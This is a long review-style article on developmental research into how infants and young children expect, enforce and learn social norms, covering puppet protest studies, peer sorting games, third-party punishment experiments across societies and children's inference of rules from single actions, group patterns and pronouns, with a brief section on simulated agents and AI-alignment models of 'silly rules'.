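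The infants' pupils widened more when the pair rejected a character who had acted like them, or welcomed one who had not, than when the reaction fitted the behaviour (p = 0.019). Angry and happy reactions, and familiar and new actions, appeared equally in the fitting and unfitting stories, so neither an angry face nor an unfamiliar action could by itself produce the result. By their first birthday, infants seem to expect a group to accept those who act like its members and shun those who don't.

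The evidence for this conclusion is limited, though. Köster and Hepach had also predicted that infants would look longer at the unfitting endings, but they found no reliable difference (p = 0.26). The pupil analysis included 29 infants, after 15 others were excluded for poor eye-tracking data. The researchers also used a longer baseline than the one they had registered in advance, because they lost too many trials with the shorter one. To check whether infants simply associate approval with anything consistent, they showed objects that moved by themselves in a consistent or an inconsistent way, and found no effect. But only 19 infants gave usable data for that comparison, with a single trial of each kind.

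Even if the result holds, it concerns what infants expect others to do. Infants may have learned that people who act differently get a cold reception, without having any view on whether they deserve it. Köster and Hepach raise this possibility themselves, though they prefer to credit infants with an implicit sense of what ought to be done. Infants might also see the happy and angry reactions as liking and disliking, with no judgment of the action.

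These findings cover expectation at 11 months, correction of a partner at 18 months, commands at two years and appeals to a general rule at three. Because the measure changes along with the age, they do not necessarily show successive steps in development. For example, a child who has not yet learned to say "must" cannot score for normative protest, even if she thinks Max broke a rule.

### When the other player has a rule too

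Unlike a puppet that accepts correction, other children answer back. In *Children's Norm Enforcement in Their Interactions With Peers*, Köymen, Lieven and colleagues put 96 German three- and five-year-olds in pairs of same-age friends and taught them sorting games. In the board game, the pieces were yellow and green hedgehogs and birds, and the board had one row headed by a yellow hedgehog and another by a green bird. A green hedgehog goes in the bird's row when sorting by colour and in the hedgehog's row when sorting by animal.

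An adult taught each child alone, so neither knew what her friend had learned. In some pairs, one child learned to sort by colour and the other by animal, and each heard only that this was "the board game". In the other pairs, each child learned both a colour game and an animal game. Then the adult told the two to play together and left the room.

At both three and five, pairs who had learned conflicting rules were more likely to have a normative dispute than pairs in which both children had learned both games and only had to choose one. In a normative dispute, each child told the other at least once how the game had to go. Five-year-olds distinguished the two situations more sharply and often asked at the start which game they would play. Three-year-olds sometimes treated a friend's move as a violation even when both had learned both games.

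Two three-year-old boys, Pete and Andre, never settled such a dispute. Pete had learned to sort by animal and Andre by colour. Pete kept saying where birds go, and Andre where green ones go. Andre took a magnet off the board and pointed out that the adult had told him so. They argued for another 66 lines of transcript after the passage that Köymen and colleagues print. Two five-year-olds, Roger and Rafael, had the same conflict, but after about twenty lines Rafael conceded that Roger was right and offered to play Roger's way first. The contrast was less clear in the whole sample. Three-year-olds took somewhat longer than five-year-olds to agree, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

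The researchers also looked at the grammar of the protests. "You have to put the blue ones in" has a person as its subject, while "The red marble goes in here" describes the rule as if it were a fact about marbles. The subject was a thing or an action in 91% of three-year-olds' normative protests and 87% of five-year-olds'. Protests that a thing "goes" or "belongs" somewhere made up 80% at age three and 66% at age five. A follow-up with harder sorting games found no difference between five- and seven-year-olds, who used this pattern in about 60% of their normative protests.

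The adult had taught the games in this wording ("All the green ones go here"), so the children were partly echoing her. Köymen and colleagues reply that everyone had heard the same instructions and the youngest used that wording most. They conclude that three-year-olds are rather dogmatic about game rules and only gradually come to see them as negotiable. This is close to what Piaget thought, though he placed the change later. But three-year-olds may also have fewer ways of phrasing an objection, and the researchers suggest that children this age have trouble putting aside their own rule or working out which one a friend has in mind. If so, some of their zeal for rules comes from the difficulty of thinking of two rules at once, and frequent protest is a poor guide to how well a child understands norms.

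Five-year-olds also respond more selectively to different kinds of violation. *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* reports two experiments with 224 children, in which three- and five-year-olds protested against both broken game rules and moral wrongs. But the five-year-olds told on the wrongdoer mostly for moral wrongs, and reacted more emotionally to them.

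### What were the children objecting to?

The control conditions show that children were not reacting to the tipping itself, but they do not rule out the three other interpretations that Brandl and colleagues proposed, in which Max has disobeyed the adult, cannot manage the game, or has failed to do what he announced. Each of these was true only when Max made his mistake, because in the control condition he had no instruction to disobey, no task to fail and no promise to break. The second daxing game has the same weakness, because Max broke his word only when he said he would dax and then built instead.

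Other experiments address the possibility that children protest because the puppet does not do what it announced. Brandl and colleagues reviewed eleven papers that used protest as a measure and marked which of their three explanations for the protest each paper left open. In several of these papers, including Keupp and colleagues' bell game study, children protested even though the puppet's actions matched its words.

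It is harder to rule out that children are objecting to disobedience. Brandl and colleagues judged that nine of the eleven papers do not rule this out. When they ran the daxing game themselves, many children looked to the adult first and stepped in only when she ignored them. Rakoczy had expected something like this, so in the pretend meal the adult turned away and read while Max ate. Otherwise, the children might have left it to her to object. A child who speaks up while the adult is turned away may be acting on her behalf.

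Brandl and colleagues count two experiments as free of all three problems. In one, by Vaish, Missana and Tomasello, a puppet said she did not like an absent puppet's drawing and tore it up. Significantly more three-year-olds protested than when she tore up a blank sheet. In the other, Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello studied how three-year-olds reacted when somebody violated property rights. The children did not need an adult to lay down a new rule in either experiment. But they already know something about hurting people and taking things, so these experiments do not show that they would defend an arbitrary rule without an adult's backing. In the sorting games, Andre cited an adult even though the pairs had none in the room.

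The objection is weaker than it seems, though. A child who corrects Max because the adult explained the game assumes the explanation applies to Max, who was not there to hear it. The child is therefore already applying a standard to more than one person. We still don't know whether the child thinks the standard would apply if the adult changed her mind.

Brandl and colleagues suspect that children first meet norms through authority, and that they grasp a norm when they see that it binds the authority too. They imagine a girl who knows that the lights go out at eight. When her mother comes in early, the girl looks at the clock and perhaps points to it, which is evidence that she understands the rule before she makes any protest. To get similar evidence from a game, they suggest promising a child a sweet for each correct daxing move and then withholding it. A child who repeats her move to show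 that she did it properly is claiming something that the rule entitles her to.

The remaining possibility is that children think Max cannot manage the game and want to help him. They may have got that idea from the warm-up, in which he bungled one task after another. Tuncgenc, Hohenberger and Rakoczy, whose experiment Brandl and colleagues discuss, tested this possibility with Turkish two- and three-year-olds. In one condition the puppet had its hands bound, tried to use the bat, complained that it couldn't hold the stick, and finally tipped the board. Children offered more help than when the puppet was merely unwilling, but they produced just as much normative protest. "It doesn't go like this" can therefore be either a tip for a struggling player or a reproach.

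So a normative protest does not always carry blame. It still implies that the child thinks there is a correct way to play, because otherwise Max would need no help. Brandl and colleagues go further and wonder whether children see a practical mistake, like the one they objected to in Kenward's 2012 experiment, where a puppet polished jewels with a marker pen. That explanation does not fit the daxing game well, because tipping the board did get the block into the gutter.

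### Is a game rule a social norm?

Brinck (2014), in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, argues that even if the child objects only to the broken rule, this tells us little about social norms, because the rule that makes an action count as daxing is only a definition. She borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between an act that misfires and one that abuses its rules. If a schoolteacher turns out to have forged her diploma, her appointment has misfired and she was never properly a teacher. If a qualified teacher plays computer games in working hours, she is still a teacher but is neglecting what teachers ought to do.

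On this account, Max isn't daxing at all, so somebody should explain the game to him. To violate a norm of daxing, he would have to use the bat and still behave improperly, for example by playing in a way that scares the other players. Brinck finds support in the children's words, such as "this is how you dax!", which sound like instruction.

The controls cannot distinguish between her reading and the normative one, since a child who is correcting the use of a word should also object only when Max claims to be daxing. Brandl and colleagues reject her reading on philosophical grounds. They hold that a rule which creates an activity also regulates the people who take it up, and that the children had learned a new action along with its name. The bell game provides empirical evidence against her reading, because the puppet said it was going to ring the bells and did, so it had not misused the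 words. Only some of the children in that condition objected to the missing clock hand, but those who did must have thought that something was wrong with how the puppet had rung the bells.

Brinck also doubts that an adult's game is typical of how children encounter rules. When children play doctor, they hand out roles and make up and change the rules as they go, whereas Monopoly players have to accept the rules in the box. Laboratory games also have fixed rules, so they may make children look more rule-bound than they are on the playground. The older pairs in the sorting study agreed between themselves on what to play, much as she describes. The three-year-olds mostly refused to give way, even though no adult was watching them, so their rigidity does not come only from the laboratory game.

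### Would a child correct an adult?

Rakoczy used a puppet because children in pilot tests were more reluctant to criticise adults. This was a sensible way to get a response, but it is unclear how much we can learn from children correcting a puppet. Packer and Moreno-Dulcey (2022), in *Theory of puppets?*, criticise psychologists' reliance on puppets and toys in research with young children, including research on how they understand rights and responsibilities. A child may well see that Max is a toy on an adult's hand, and correcting him could be part of the fun.

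In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, Kim, Decety and colleagues (2021) observed how children react when an adult misbehaves. The children were four and a half years old on average. Of the 46 whose reactions they report, 16 protested while the adult misbehaved and 30 kept quiet. Among those who protested, eight only hinted at their objection, five said in normative terms that the act was wrong, and three repeated the rule.

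By comparison, 17 of 24 younger children corrected Max at least once during the pretend meal. The comparison is loose because Kim and colleagues studied a moral misdeed rather than a slip in a game, scored the responses differently, and had no puppet condition. Of the 30 children in their study who did not protest, 17 looked uncomfortable, uneasy or angry while they watched, and 12 reported the adult when a research assistant came back into the room. Together with the 16 who protested, 28 of the 46 children either confronted the adult or reported the misdeed. Reporting an adult is a safer way to uphold a norm than confronting them, and a researcher who recorded only protest would have missed it.

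Shyness may not be the only reason some children stay silent. Kim and colleagues also recorded the children's brain activity while they looked at pictures of one character harming or helping another. In the children who had not protested, one early response, within about a third of a second, was weaker for harm than for help, a difference that did not appear in the children who had protested. Kim and colleagues think a quick, automatic evaluation lies behind stepping in, which would mean that some of the quiet children registered the harm differently. The analysis included only 42 children, so this finding is tentative.

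Rakoczy (2022) defends the use of puppets in research, arguing that some questions about young children can only be studied with them. His example is norm enforcement. To learn how a child treats a peer who breaks a rule, researchers have to watch what she does spontaneously, and an adult is not her peer. But in the sorting games children also corrected real peers, so peers can take the place of puppets, at least from the age of three and a half.

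The control conditions answer part of the objection that puppets make children bolder. Max was a puppet in every condition, but children still singled out his mistakes for protest. Three-year-olds protested at half of his mistakes at the pretend meal, but we can't infer from this how often they would correct a person. They probably correct adults much less often.

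## What do children learn from seeing others corrected or punished?

When a three-year-old tells Max "It does not go like this!", she is enforcing a rule. Another child who overheard her could learn the rule from that remark, even without having seen an adult teach the game. According to *The development of punishment*, the summary of a Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD) symposium, most studies have looked at how children punish others, and few at how punishment teaches them norms.

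### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Verbal protest is the mildest way to enforce a rule. A child goes further when she makes a wrongdoer lose something. If the wrongdoer did nothing to her, psychologists call this third-party punishment, and revenge cannot be her reason.

In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, Ben Kenward and Therese Östh (2012) wanted to see whether four-year-olds would punish a wrongdoer themselves, rather than just agree with an adult that the wrongdoer should "get into trouble". They proposed two studies in which children would believe they were punishing real people, but the ethics board in Uppsala rejected both, so they used dolls. Each of 32 children watched four short stories in which one child doll attacked another without provocation while two adult dolls looked on. One adult doll did nothing. The other said that one of the child dolls would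 get no sweets and no television, choosing the attacker in two stories and the victim in the other two. The experimenters then replayed each story up to the attack and let the child decide what a grown-up doll should do next.

After seeing an adult doll punish the attacker in a story, four-year-olds made their own doll punish or tell off the attacker in 34% of trials, and never the victim. After seeing the victim punished, they punished or told off the attacker in 22% of trials and the victim in 14%. Kenward and Östh conclude that four-year-olds' tendency to punish a wrongdoer is stronger than their tendency to copy an adult, which is surprising given how faithfully children copy useless actions. But 22% and 14% are close, and the test that showed a preference for punishing the attacker combined both kinds of story. Seven children also punished the victim at least once after an adult doll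 had done so.

Half of the children never punished or told off anyone. Those who did may have been acting the way they knew grown-ups act, since some invented familiar penalties such as sending a doll home to bed. Kenward and Östh accept that this could be part of the explanation, but they think the children also believed that the attacker deserved to be punished. Otherwise, they argue, the adults in the room should have had more influence on whom the children punished.

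Later experiments tested whether children would give something up to punish others. Kenward returned to the question in *Five-year-olds punish antisocial adults* (2015) and found only one earlier study in which young children could penalise someone who had really broken a norm. In that study, *Development of in-group favoritism in children's third-party punishment of selfishness* (Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken, 2014), children gave up sweets to take sweets away from a child who had shared selfishly. Researchers have since used versions of this game in several countries.

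In the game, two absent children have supposedly divided six sweets between them. The divider either kept all six or shared them equally. The participant has sweets of her own and decides whether the split should stand. If she accepts it, she puts one of her sweets in a green box, whose contents she will take home. If she rejects it, she puts one in a red box and loses it, and neither absent child gets anything. In another version, rejecting the split doesn't affect how many sweets she has, because her sweet ends up in the same container whichever opening she uses.

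McAuliffe, Jordan and Warneken's *Costly third-party punishment in young children* (2015) found that six-year-olds rejected unfair splits more often than fair ones, while five-year-olds did not. Children punished less when they had to give something up to do it, but they were still willing to. This willingness may begin before six, though. Neuroscience News' *Young children willing to punish misbehavior, even at personal cost* reports on experiments by Yudkin, Van Bavel and Rhodes in which children as young as three gave something up to punish a wrongdoer who had spoiled another child's artwork. A three-year-old may understand this offence more easily than an unfair division of sweets between two children she has never met.

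In the sweets game, a child who rejects a selfish split cannot be helping the victim, who gets nothing either way, or defending herself. However, rejecting a split of six and none leaves both the divider and the victim with none, so a child who simply dislikes unequal outcomes would reject it even if she did not blame the divider. Researchers also disagree about whether people punish on others' behalf out of self-interest or out of a commitment to fairness. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) argues for a commitment to fairness.

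Group loyalty also affects punishment. In the 2014 game, children threw away some of their own Skittles to punish others, according to Yale Daily News' *In group punishment emerges early* (2014). Six-year-olds were more likely to do this when a member of another group had been unfair to a member of their own. Eight-year-olds also punished members of the other group more, but did so equally often regardless of the victim's group. A norm against selfishness should apply to everyone in the same situation, so the six-year-olds' uneven punishment suggests that they were partly taking sides.

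In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) used a later version of the game with 535 children aged five to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. Children in all six countries rejected selfish splits more often than equal ones. Having to give up a sweet to punish had a less consistent effect. It made children in Canada and the United States punish less, but it made children in Uganda more likely to punish selfishness. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a child who stops punishing when it requires a greater sacrifice cares less about the norm, or that the sacrifice means the same thing to every child.

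### Can a baby punish?

Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, let eight-month-olds control events on a monitor with their gaze. Two simple shapes with eyes appeared, and whenever the infant's gaze settled on one, a stone fell and crushed it. After ten such trials, the infant watched one shape attack the other, then had ten more trials. If infants wanted to punish the aggressor, they should look at it more often after the attack than before.

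The attack did change where infants looked, but the evidence from the first group of 24 infants was weak. Their results were only about 2.5 times as likely if the attack had changed where they looked as if it hadn't. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 24 new infants, the ratio rose to about 24.

Three more groups tested simpler explanations. Infants might just find an aggressor interesting, but they did not look at it more when something soft fell and did no harm. They might expect an aggressor to be crushed without trying to make it happen, but their looking did not change when the stone responded to only half of their looks. They might also be reacting to a collision and not to an attack, but their looking again showed no reliable change when the researchers removed the shapes' eyes and ability to move by themselves. This last result is the least certain, because the data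 were only about 1.7 times as likely if the infants' looking had not changed as if it had.

Even if eight-month-olds want bad things to happen to aggressors, this does not show that they enforce norms. An infant gives up nothing by looking. Infants also already dislike hitting, so one who crushes the aggressor by looking at it may be reacting to harm without any idea of a shared standard. The experiment suggests that the motive to punish appears early, but it does not show how a child learns which harmless acts her own group will punish.

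### Learning from someone else's punishment

A child who sees an adult scold somebody could learn that the act was wrong, or only that this adult is angry and best not provoked. An experiment by Repacholi and Meltzoff, described in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014), shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Eighteen-month-olds watched an adult do something with an object, such as pulling a toy dumbbell apart, and then saw another adult react angrily or neutrally. The children copied the action less after an angry reaction, but only if the angry adult could see what they were doing.

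So seeing someone else sanctioned changed what the toddlers did. But a toddler who had learned that people must not pull dumbbells apart would have reason to hold back whether or not anyone was watching. The simpler reading is that she was avoiding trouble. This is not conclusive, because even people who accept a rule sometimes break it when nobody is looking.

Turner and colleagues then tested how much a group's reaction matters compared with what its members do. Social psychologists call what most people do a descriptive norm and what most people approve of an injunctive norm. The researchers showed 44 three-year-olds videos of five adults taking a toy out of an unfamiliar device. The first four adults all used a slow method that included useless steps, and the fifth used a quicker one. The first four then either approved ("Yes, that's a great way to do it!"), disapproved ("No, that's not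 how you do it!") or did not react. Each child saw this with three devices and could play with each one freely.

Because the videos showed the fifth adult's turn twice, a comparison group saw each method three times. Three adults used the slow method once each, and one adult used the quick method three times. The table shows how often, out of three devices, children began with the group's slow method.

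| What the group did after the quick method | Average number of devices on which children tried the slow method first |
|---|---|
| Approved | 2.91 |
| Disapproved | 2.81 |
| Did not react | 2.45 |
| Did not react, and children saw both methods equally often | 2.18 |

Children copied the group almost every time, and the kind of reaction made no reliable difference. They kept using the slow method even after the group had praised the quick one. Turner and colleagues conclude that children this age follow what a group does rather than what it approves of. They contrast this with questionnaire studies, in which adults' intentions follow what others approve of more closely.

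The experiment is weaker evidence about disapproval than it seems. When the group disapproved of the quick method, it also used the slow one, so children would have acted the same whether they heeded the disapproval or just copied what the group did. Children also already copied the slow method so often that disapproval could have increased copying only slightly. Praise for the quick method ("That's a great way to do it") only permitted it and didn't imply that the slow one was wrong. With 11 children in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

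A decisive test would need a group that condemns what its own members do. Turner and colleagues considered this but thought it too unlike ordinary life. They add that a caregiver's reaction, or one directed at the child herself, might have a stronger effect. Kanngiesser and colleagues found that children in eight societies took up a game rule after a peer corrected them, but those children were learning from their own mistakes rather than somebody else's.

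There is clearer evidence that children learn whom to punish by watching others. Salali et al. (2015) showed 245 children aged three to eight a model who gave something up to punish someone who had made an offer. Children of all ages copied the model, whether the model punished unequal offers or equal ones, and older children copied more. In the doll stories, by contrast, children often refused to go along with an unjust punishment. Perhaps four-year-olds are surer that hitting is wrong than that sharing equally is right, so an adult's example influences their response to hitting less.

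However, a child who copies the punishment of an equal offer may only be copying the action, as she would copy someone who taps a box with a stick, without concluding that equal offers are wrong. Researchers could test this by letting her then make her own offers. If she took the punishment as evidence of a norm, she should become less willing to share equally.

Even when adults state a norm outright, children's existing views affect how readily they follow it. According to McAuliffe and colleagues, House and colleagues told children that selfishness was bad and punishing it was good, that equal sharing was bad and punishing it was good, or that either was fine. The children could then give up something of their own to take something from a person who had shared equally or selfishly. They followed the norm against selfishness more readily than the norm against equal sharing. *Social norms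 and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, a study of 603 children aged four to 14 in six societies, found that such statements began to affect punishment in middle childhood, and only in some of the societies.

Who does the punishing may matter too. At the SRCD symposium, Young-eun Lee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented work whose title says that children selectively learn what is right or wrong from punishment by a legitimate authority. This would be sensible, because a child who took every unpleasant response as a sign of wrongdoing would learn a bully's preferences as though they were rules.

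### Correction in daily life

Outside the laboratory, children get different responses to different kinds of wrongdoing. Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel observed preschools for their 1978 paper *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*. When one child hit another or took a toy, both children and adults responded. When a child broke a convention, usually only adults responded. Judith Smetana (1984), in *Toddlers' Social Interactions regarding Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, found a similar pattern among toddlers in day care. Caregivers tended to answer moral transgressions by pointing to the harm and to the other child's rights, and conventional ones by telling the child to stop or mentioning rules and order.

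When a toddler hits somebody, the victim cries and perhaps hits back, and an adult explains that hitting hurts. A toddler who stands on a chair at snack time has only the adult's word that this is wrong. Other people's responses are therefore most of the evidence a child has about arbitrary conventions, whereas a child might work out that hitting is bad even if nobody ever punished it.

These observations show that information about the difference between moral and conventional rules is available in the responses from a very early age. They do not prove that children learn the difference this way. The observers had already sorted the events into the two categories, and adults may respond differently because the children already understand the difference.

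They are also hard to reconcile with the daxing study. Preschoolers seldom object when a classmate breaks a convention, but they do when Max breaks one. One reason for the difference may be that the nursery's conventions belong to the adults, who are there to enforce them, while a child who has just learned to dax is playing the game herself and has a part in how it goes. Another may be that an experimenter deliberately gives the child a chance to speak, which a busy teacher doesn't.

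### What silly rules could teach a learner

Many rules that adults enforce have no obvious benefit. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield call these "silly rules" and argue that a group can be better off for enforcing them. They were writing about machines that would have to learn human rules, but the argument applies to any newcomer.

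A group's rule against stealing protects a newcomer only if enough people will act when somebody breaks it. Thefts are rare, so she may wait a long time to find out whether they will. But if the group also has a dress code, she will see people break it every week, and she can watch how the others respond.

A child could learn how strict a group is from only a few reactions to violations. Suppose she thinks the group is equally likely to be strict, responding to 90% of violations, or lax, responding to 30%. Each correction she sees triples the odds that the group is strict, because a correction is three times as likely in a strict group. Starting from even odds, seeing one theft punished would bring them to three to one, and seeing four breaches of the dress code corrected would bring them to 81 to one. She learns even faster when nobody reacts, since a strict group ignores 10% of violations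 and a lax group ignores 70%. After two ignored breaches, the odds would be 49 to one that the group is lax.

In the model, silly rules made a group more robust and more adaptable. Members who wrongly suspected that enforcement was failing soon saw that it was working, and members of a group where it had failed found out sooner. Following silly rules takes effort, so they help only when the information they give about enforcement is worth more than that effort.

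The argument holds only if people who enforce the dress code would also act against a thief. This is doubtful for children, since five-year-olds protest against broken game rules but tell on people mainly for moral wrongs. A toddler in Smetana's day-care centres who watched adults enforce conventions would have learned that the adults were willing to act, but not much about whether the other children were. The newcomer in the model also already knows the rules and is unsure only whether people will enforce them, while a child often has to learn both the rule and whether people enforce it from the same scolding.

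Raphael Köster (not the Köster of the infant pupil study) and colleagues proposed another benefit in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). They simulated agents that gathered berries and learned by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat whatever had brought them reward. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so the agents had trouble connecting their illness with what they had eaten.

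In some simulations, eating a poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it became visibly marked, and the others could gain reward by penalising it. Agents avoided the poison better under this taboo because the penalty came soon after eating, while the illness came later. The group as a whole did even better when a harmless berry was also taboo, although this put good food off limits.

The extra taboo helped because it produced more marked agents, which gave the others more practice at recognising and penalising them. The others therefore learned to do so sooner. Offenders were then penalised more reliably and learned to avoid both berries, including the harmful one. The researchers also tested individual agents and found that learning to obey the taboos depended on other agents first learning to enforce them.

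This order arose because no agent knew how to punish at the start of the simulation, so none could learn from being punished. A child is born among adults who already enforce rules, so the practice that helped the agents may matter much less to her. The researchers also built in the reward for punishing, so the simulation cannot explain why three-year-olds correct Max or why six-year-olds give up sweets.

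A simulation like this can show that a mechanism works under stated assumptions, but only experiments with children can show whether it operates in them. Researchers could teach two groups of children the same new game, with one rule that helps the players and several people who break it and get corrected. For one group, the game would also include a pointless rule that the players enforce just as firmly. If the argument about silly rules applies to children, that group should be quicker to follow and enforce the useful rule. Both groups would have to see the same number of corrections for breaking the useful rule, since otherwise one group might learn it faster because it had more chances to do so.

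## How much evidence does a child need to treat a pattern as a rule?

Corrections and punishments show a child that a rule exists, but often she sees neither. When an adult does something with an unfamiliar object and nobody comments, she has to decide whether everyone should do it that way or whether the adult just felt like it. In the daxing study, the adult signaled that there was a rule by naming the game and treating the other method as a mistake. Later experiments removed such hints to find out how little evidence a three-year-old needs to infer a rule.

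### One action, seen once

In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested 64 three-year-olds with four sets of odd objects, one of which included the Styrofoam board and block. An adult did something with the objects, such as pushing the block along the board with a suction cup. He never named the activity or said there was a right way to do it. The child then had a turn, after hearing only "Now, you can have that." Finally, Max did something different with the same objects, such as tipping the board.

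The researchers varied how the adult behaved toward the child and how familiar he seemed with the objects. Half of the children watched an adult who called them by name and looked them in the eye, as a teacher would. The other half watched a stranger working at the next table who never looked at them. For some children in each half, the adult took the objects out of his own box and acted confidently. For the others, he opened a box he had apparently never seen before, said "Huh, what's that?" and shrugged as he went along.

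Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know what he was doing, and in 1.13 when he seemed to be improvising. Whether he addressed the child made no significant difference (p = 0.93). Of the 16 children who watched the confident stranger, 14 protested at least once, compared with 15 of the 16 who watched the confident teacher.

This is evidence against part of natural pedagogy, a theory proposed by the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely. They hold that signals such as making eye contact and using a child's name lead the child to treat what follows as general knowledge. In this experiment, children generalised just as readily from a stranger who ignored them, and less from an attentive adult who was making it up.

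Children also copied the confident adult more, so perhaps they were only defending what they had just done themselves. But in tasks where they had copied the whole action, children still protested more after a confident demonstration (70% of the time) than after an improvised one (42%). Children who had not copied the action at all hardly ever objected to Max.

The confident adult had given the children some reason to think that the action was established. It is harder to explain why children protested in about a quarter of the tasks after an adult had improvised. Max's blunders during the warm-up may have led them to watch for mistakes, or children may assume that adults' actions follow rules unless they learn otherwise.

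Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested these possibilities in two experiments with 48 three-year-olds each. In the second, an adult found junk on the child's chair and put it in a rubbish bag. Later, an adult took two things out of the bag, laughed at them and did something pointless, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. For some children, the adult said "Look!" and showed them the action. The others saw a stranger at the next table do it, either deliberately or by accident, saying "Oops!" Max then moved the shell in a different way, with much the same result. The first experiment was similar, except that the objects came from the adult's own bag and some were manufactured tools.

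The table gives the average number of tasks, out of four, in which children protested.

| What the child saw | Objects from the adult's bag | Junk from the rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| An adult showed her the action | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| A stranger did it deliberately | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| A stranger did it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidents. Max had made mistakes in the warm-up for every group, so if his mistakes had only made the children more watchful, they should have protested as much after an accident. Again, children who had been shown the action did not differ reliably from those who had watched a stranger, although groups of 16 are too small to rule out a modest effect of teaching.

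Schmidt and colleagues call this readiness to see a norm where nobody has signalled one "promiscuous normativity". The name is modelled on "promiscuous teleology", the psychologist Deborah Kelemen's term for young children's tendency to think that natural things exist for a purpose. According to Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds infer how things ought to be merely from how they are, which David Hume held that nobody can do. The researchers limit this claim to actions that are deliberate, arbitrary and apparently done for their own sake, since a child cannot suppose that everything people do is compulsory.

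The children protested infrequently, though. With the junk, they did not protest Max's action in about four out of five tasks, even after a deliberate demonstration. Schmidt and colleagues note that studies using similar methods have found similar rates of protest, in some cases even when the adult had introduced the action in normative words.

The kind of protest matters more, because the averages combine normative objections with commands such as "Push it with this one!", reports to the adult that Max was doing it differently, and wordless demonstrations of the adult's method. A child who enjoyed pushing the shell might want to show Max how, without thinking that he had done anything wrong. If the adult's action had looked accidental, she would have had no trick to show him. So the comparison with accidents shows that children noticed whether the adult acted on purpose, but not that every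 child who intervened had a rule in mind.

### When the pattern belongs to a group

A child usually has more evidence than one person's behaviour. She may notice that the boys in her nursery have short hair, or that her family eats soup before the main course. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, studied whether children turn such group patterns into rules about how group members should behave. They told children aged 4 to 13, and adults, about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who differed only in morally neutral ways, such as what they ate. Participants then judged individuals who behaved like their own group or like the other one, such as a Hibble who played with the toys Glerks usually play with.

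The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* describes children who learned only what a group called Hibbles do, and were not told that Hibbles had to do it. The children still thought that individuals should behave like the rest of their group and that it was bad if they did not. This tendency weakened with age, and adults did not make the same judgments.

Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, suggest that promiscuous normativity explains this result as well as overimitation. On their view, children almost seem to assume that norms govern social actions unless told otherwise. Other researchers think the judgments have a source that isn't specific to social norms.

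*Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* reports studies with 747 people, both adults and children aged four to nine. Children said it was wrong for a member of an invented group of people, or of an invented kind of animal, to behave untypically. A default belief about human actions would not explain their judgments about the animals. By "wrong" they might have meant something like "not a proper one", as an adult might say that something is wrong with a dog that never barks. Schmidt and Rakoczy cite Jerome Kagan's observation that children in their second year are already concerned when a tool or other artefact departs from its usual form, and use words like "broken". A child who sees a Hibble with the wrong toys as defective in this way has not necessarily judged that the Hibble has a duty to other Hibbles to put the toys down.

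In *The Role of Biases in Explanation*, Tworek and Cimpian argue that people move from "is" to "ought" because of how they explain patterns. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, someone may answer that roses are beautiful and overlook history or advertising. If the custom seems to exist because of the roses themselves, it is natural to conclude that giving them is good. Results from the paper's five studies with 629 children and adults were consistent with this account. If it is right, a child who learned that Hibbles eat red berries only because no others grow near their homes should be less inclined to disapprove of a Hibble who eats a purple one.

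Young children also confuse what usually happens with what can happen. *Differentiating "could" from "should"* (Shtulman and Phillips, 2018) describes how they call both impossible and improbable events "impossible". A four-year-old may therefore find it hard to see a regular pattern as something that just happens to be so. This would also help explain why older children make fewer such judgments.

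These explanations apply better to the Hibbles than to Max. Roberts and his colleagues asked children to judge the Hibble, so even a child who only found him odd had to answer. The children watching Max could stay silent, and those who spoke up had seen only one person's action, with no group or pattern to explain.

### "You" and "we"

Much of what children hear about other people comes as generic statements, such as "Hibbles eat red berries", which describe a whole group without specifying how many members they apply to. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites a suggestion by the psychologists Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes that a child who hears "Italians eat pasta" may come to believe that Italians are an objectively different kind of people. The child may take the sentence as a fact about what Italians are like and how each of them should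 behave, although it only describes what they do.

Pronouns can also signal a rule. Child & Family Blog's *Communicating Social Norms to Children* explains that "I whisper in libraries" may describe a personal preference, while "you whisper in libraries" expresses a rule for everyone. But "you" can mean the person being spoken to, so a child has to work out which meaning the speaker intends.

Orvell, Kross and Gelman (2018), in *That's how “you” do it*, asked 132 children aged three to ten about what people generally do (such as "What do you do with bikes?") and about their own tastes (such as "What do you like to do with bikes?"). In a further study, parents talked with 28 children aged two to four about how people should behave. Preschoolers already used "you" to mean people in general when talking about what people do or should do.

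Children also use these pronouns to identify rules they haven't met before. In *Learning the rules of the game*, Orvell, Elli and colleagues (2022) described unfamiliar actions to 146 children aged four to nine, using "you" or "we" for some and "I" for others. Children were more likely to take an action as the correct one when the speaker had used "you" or "we", and to pick that speaker as the person following the rules. The effect was stronger when they heard the general pronouns first. The study found no significant differences between ages.

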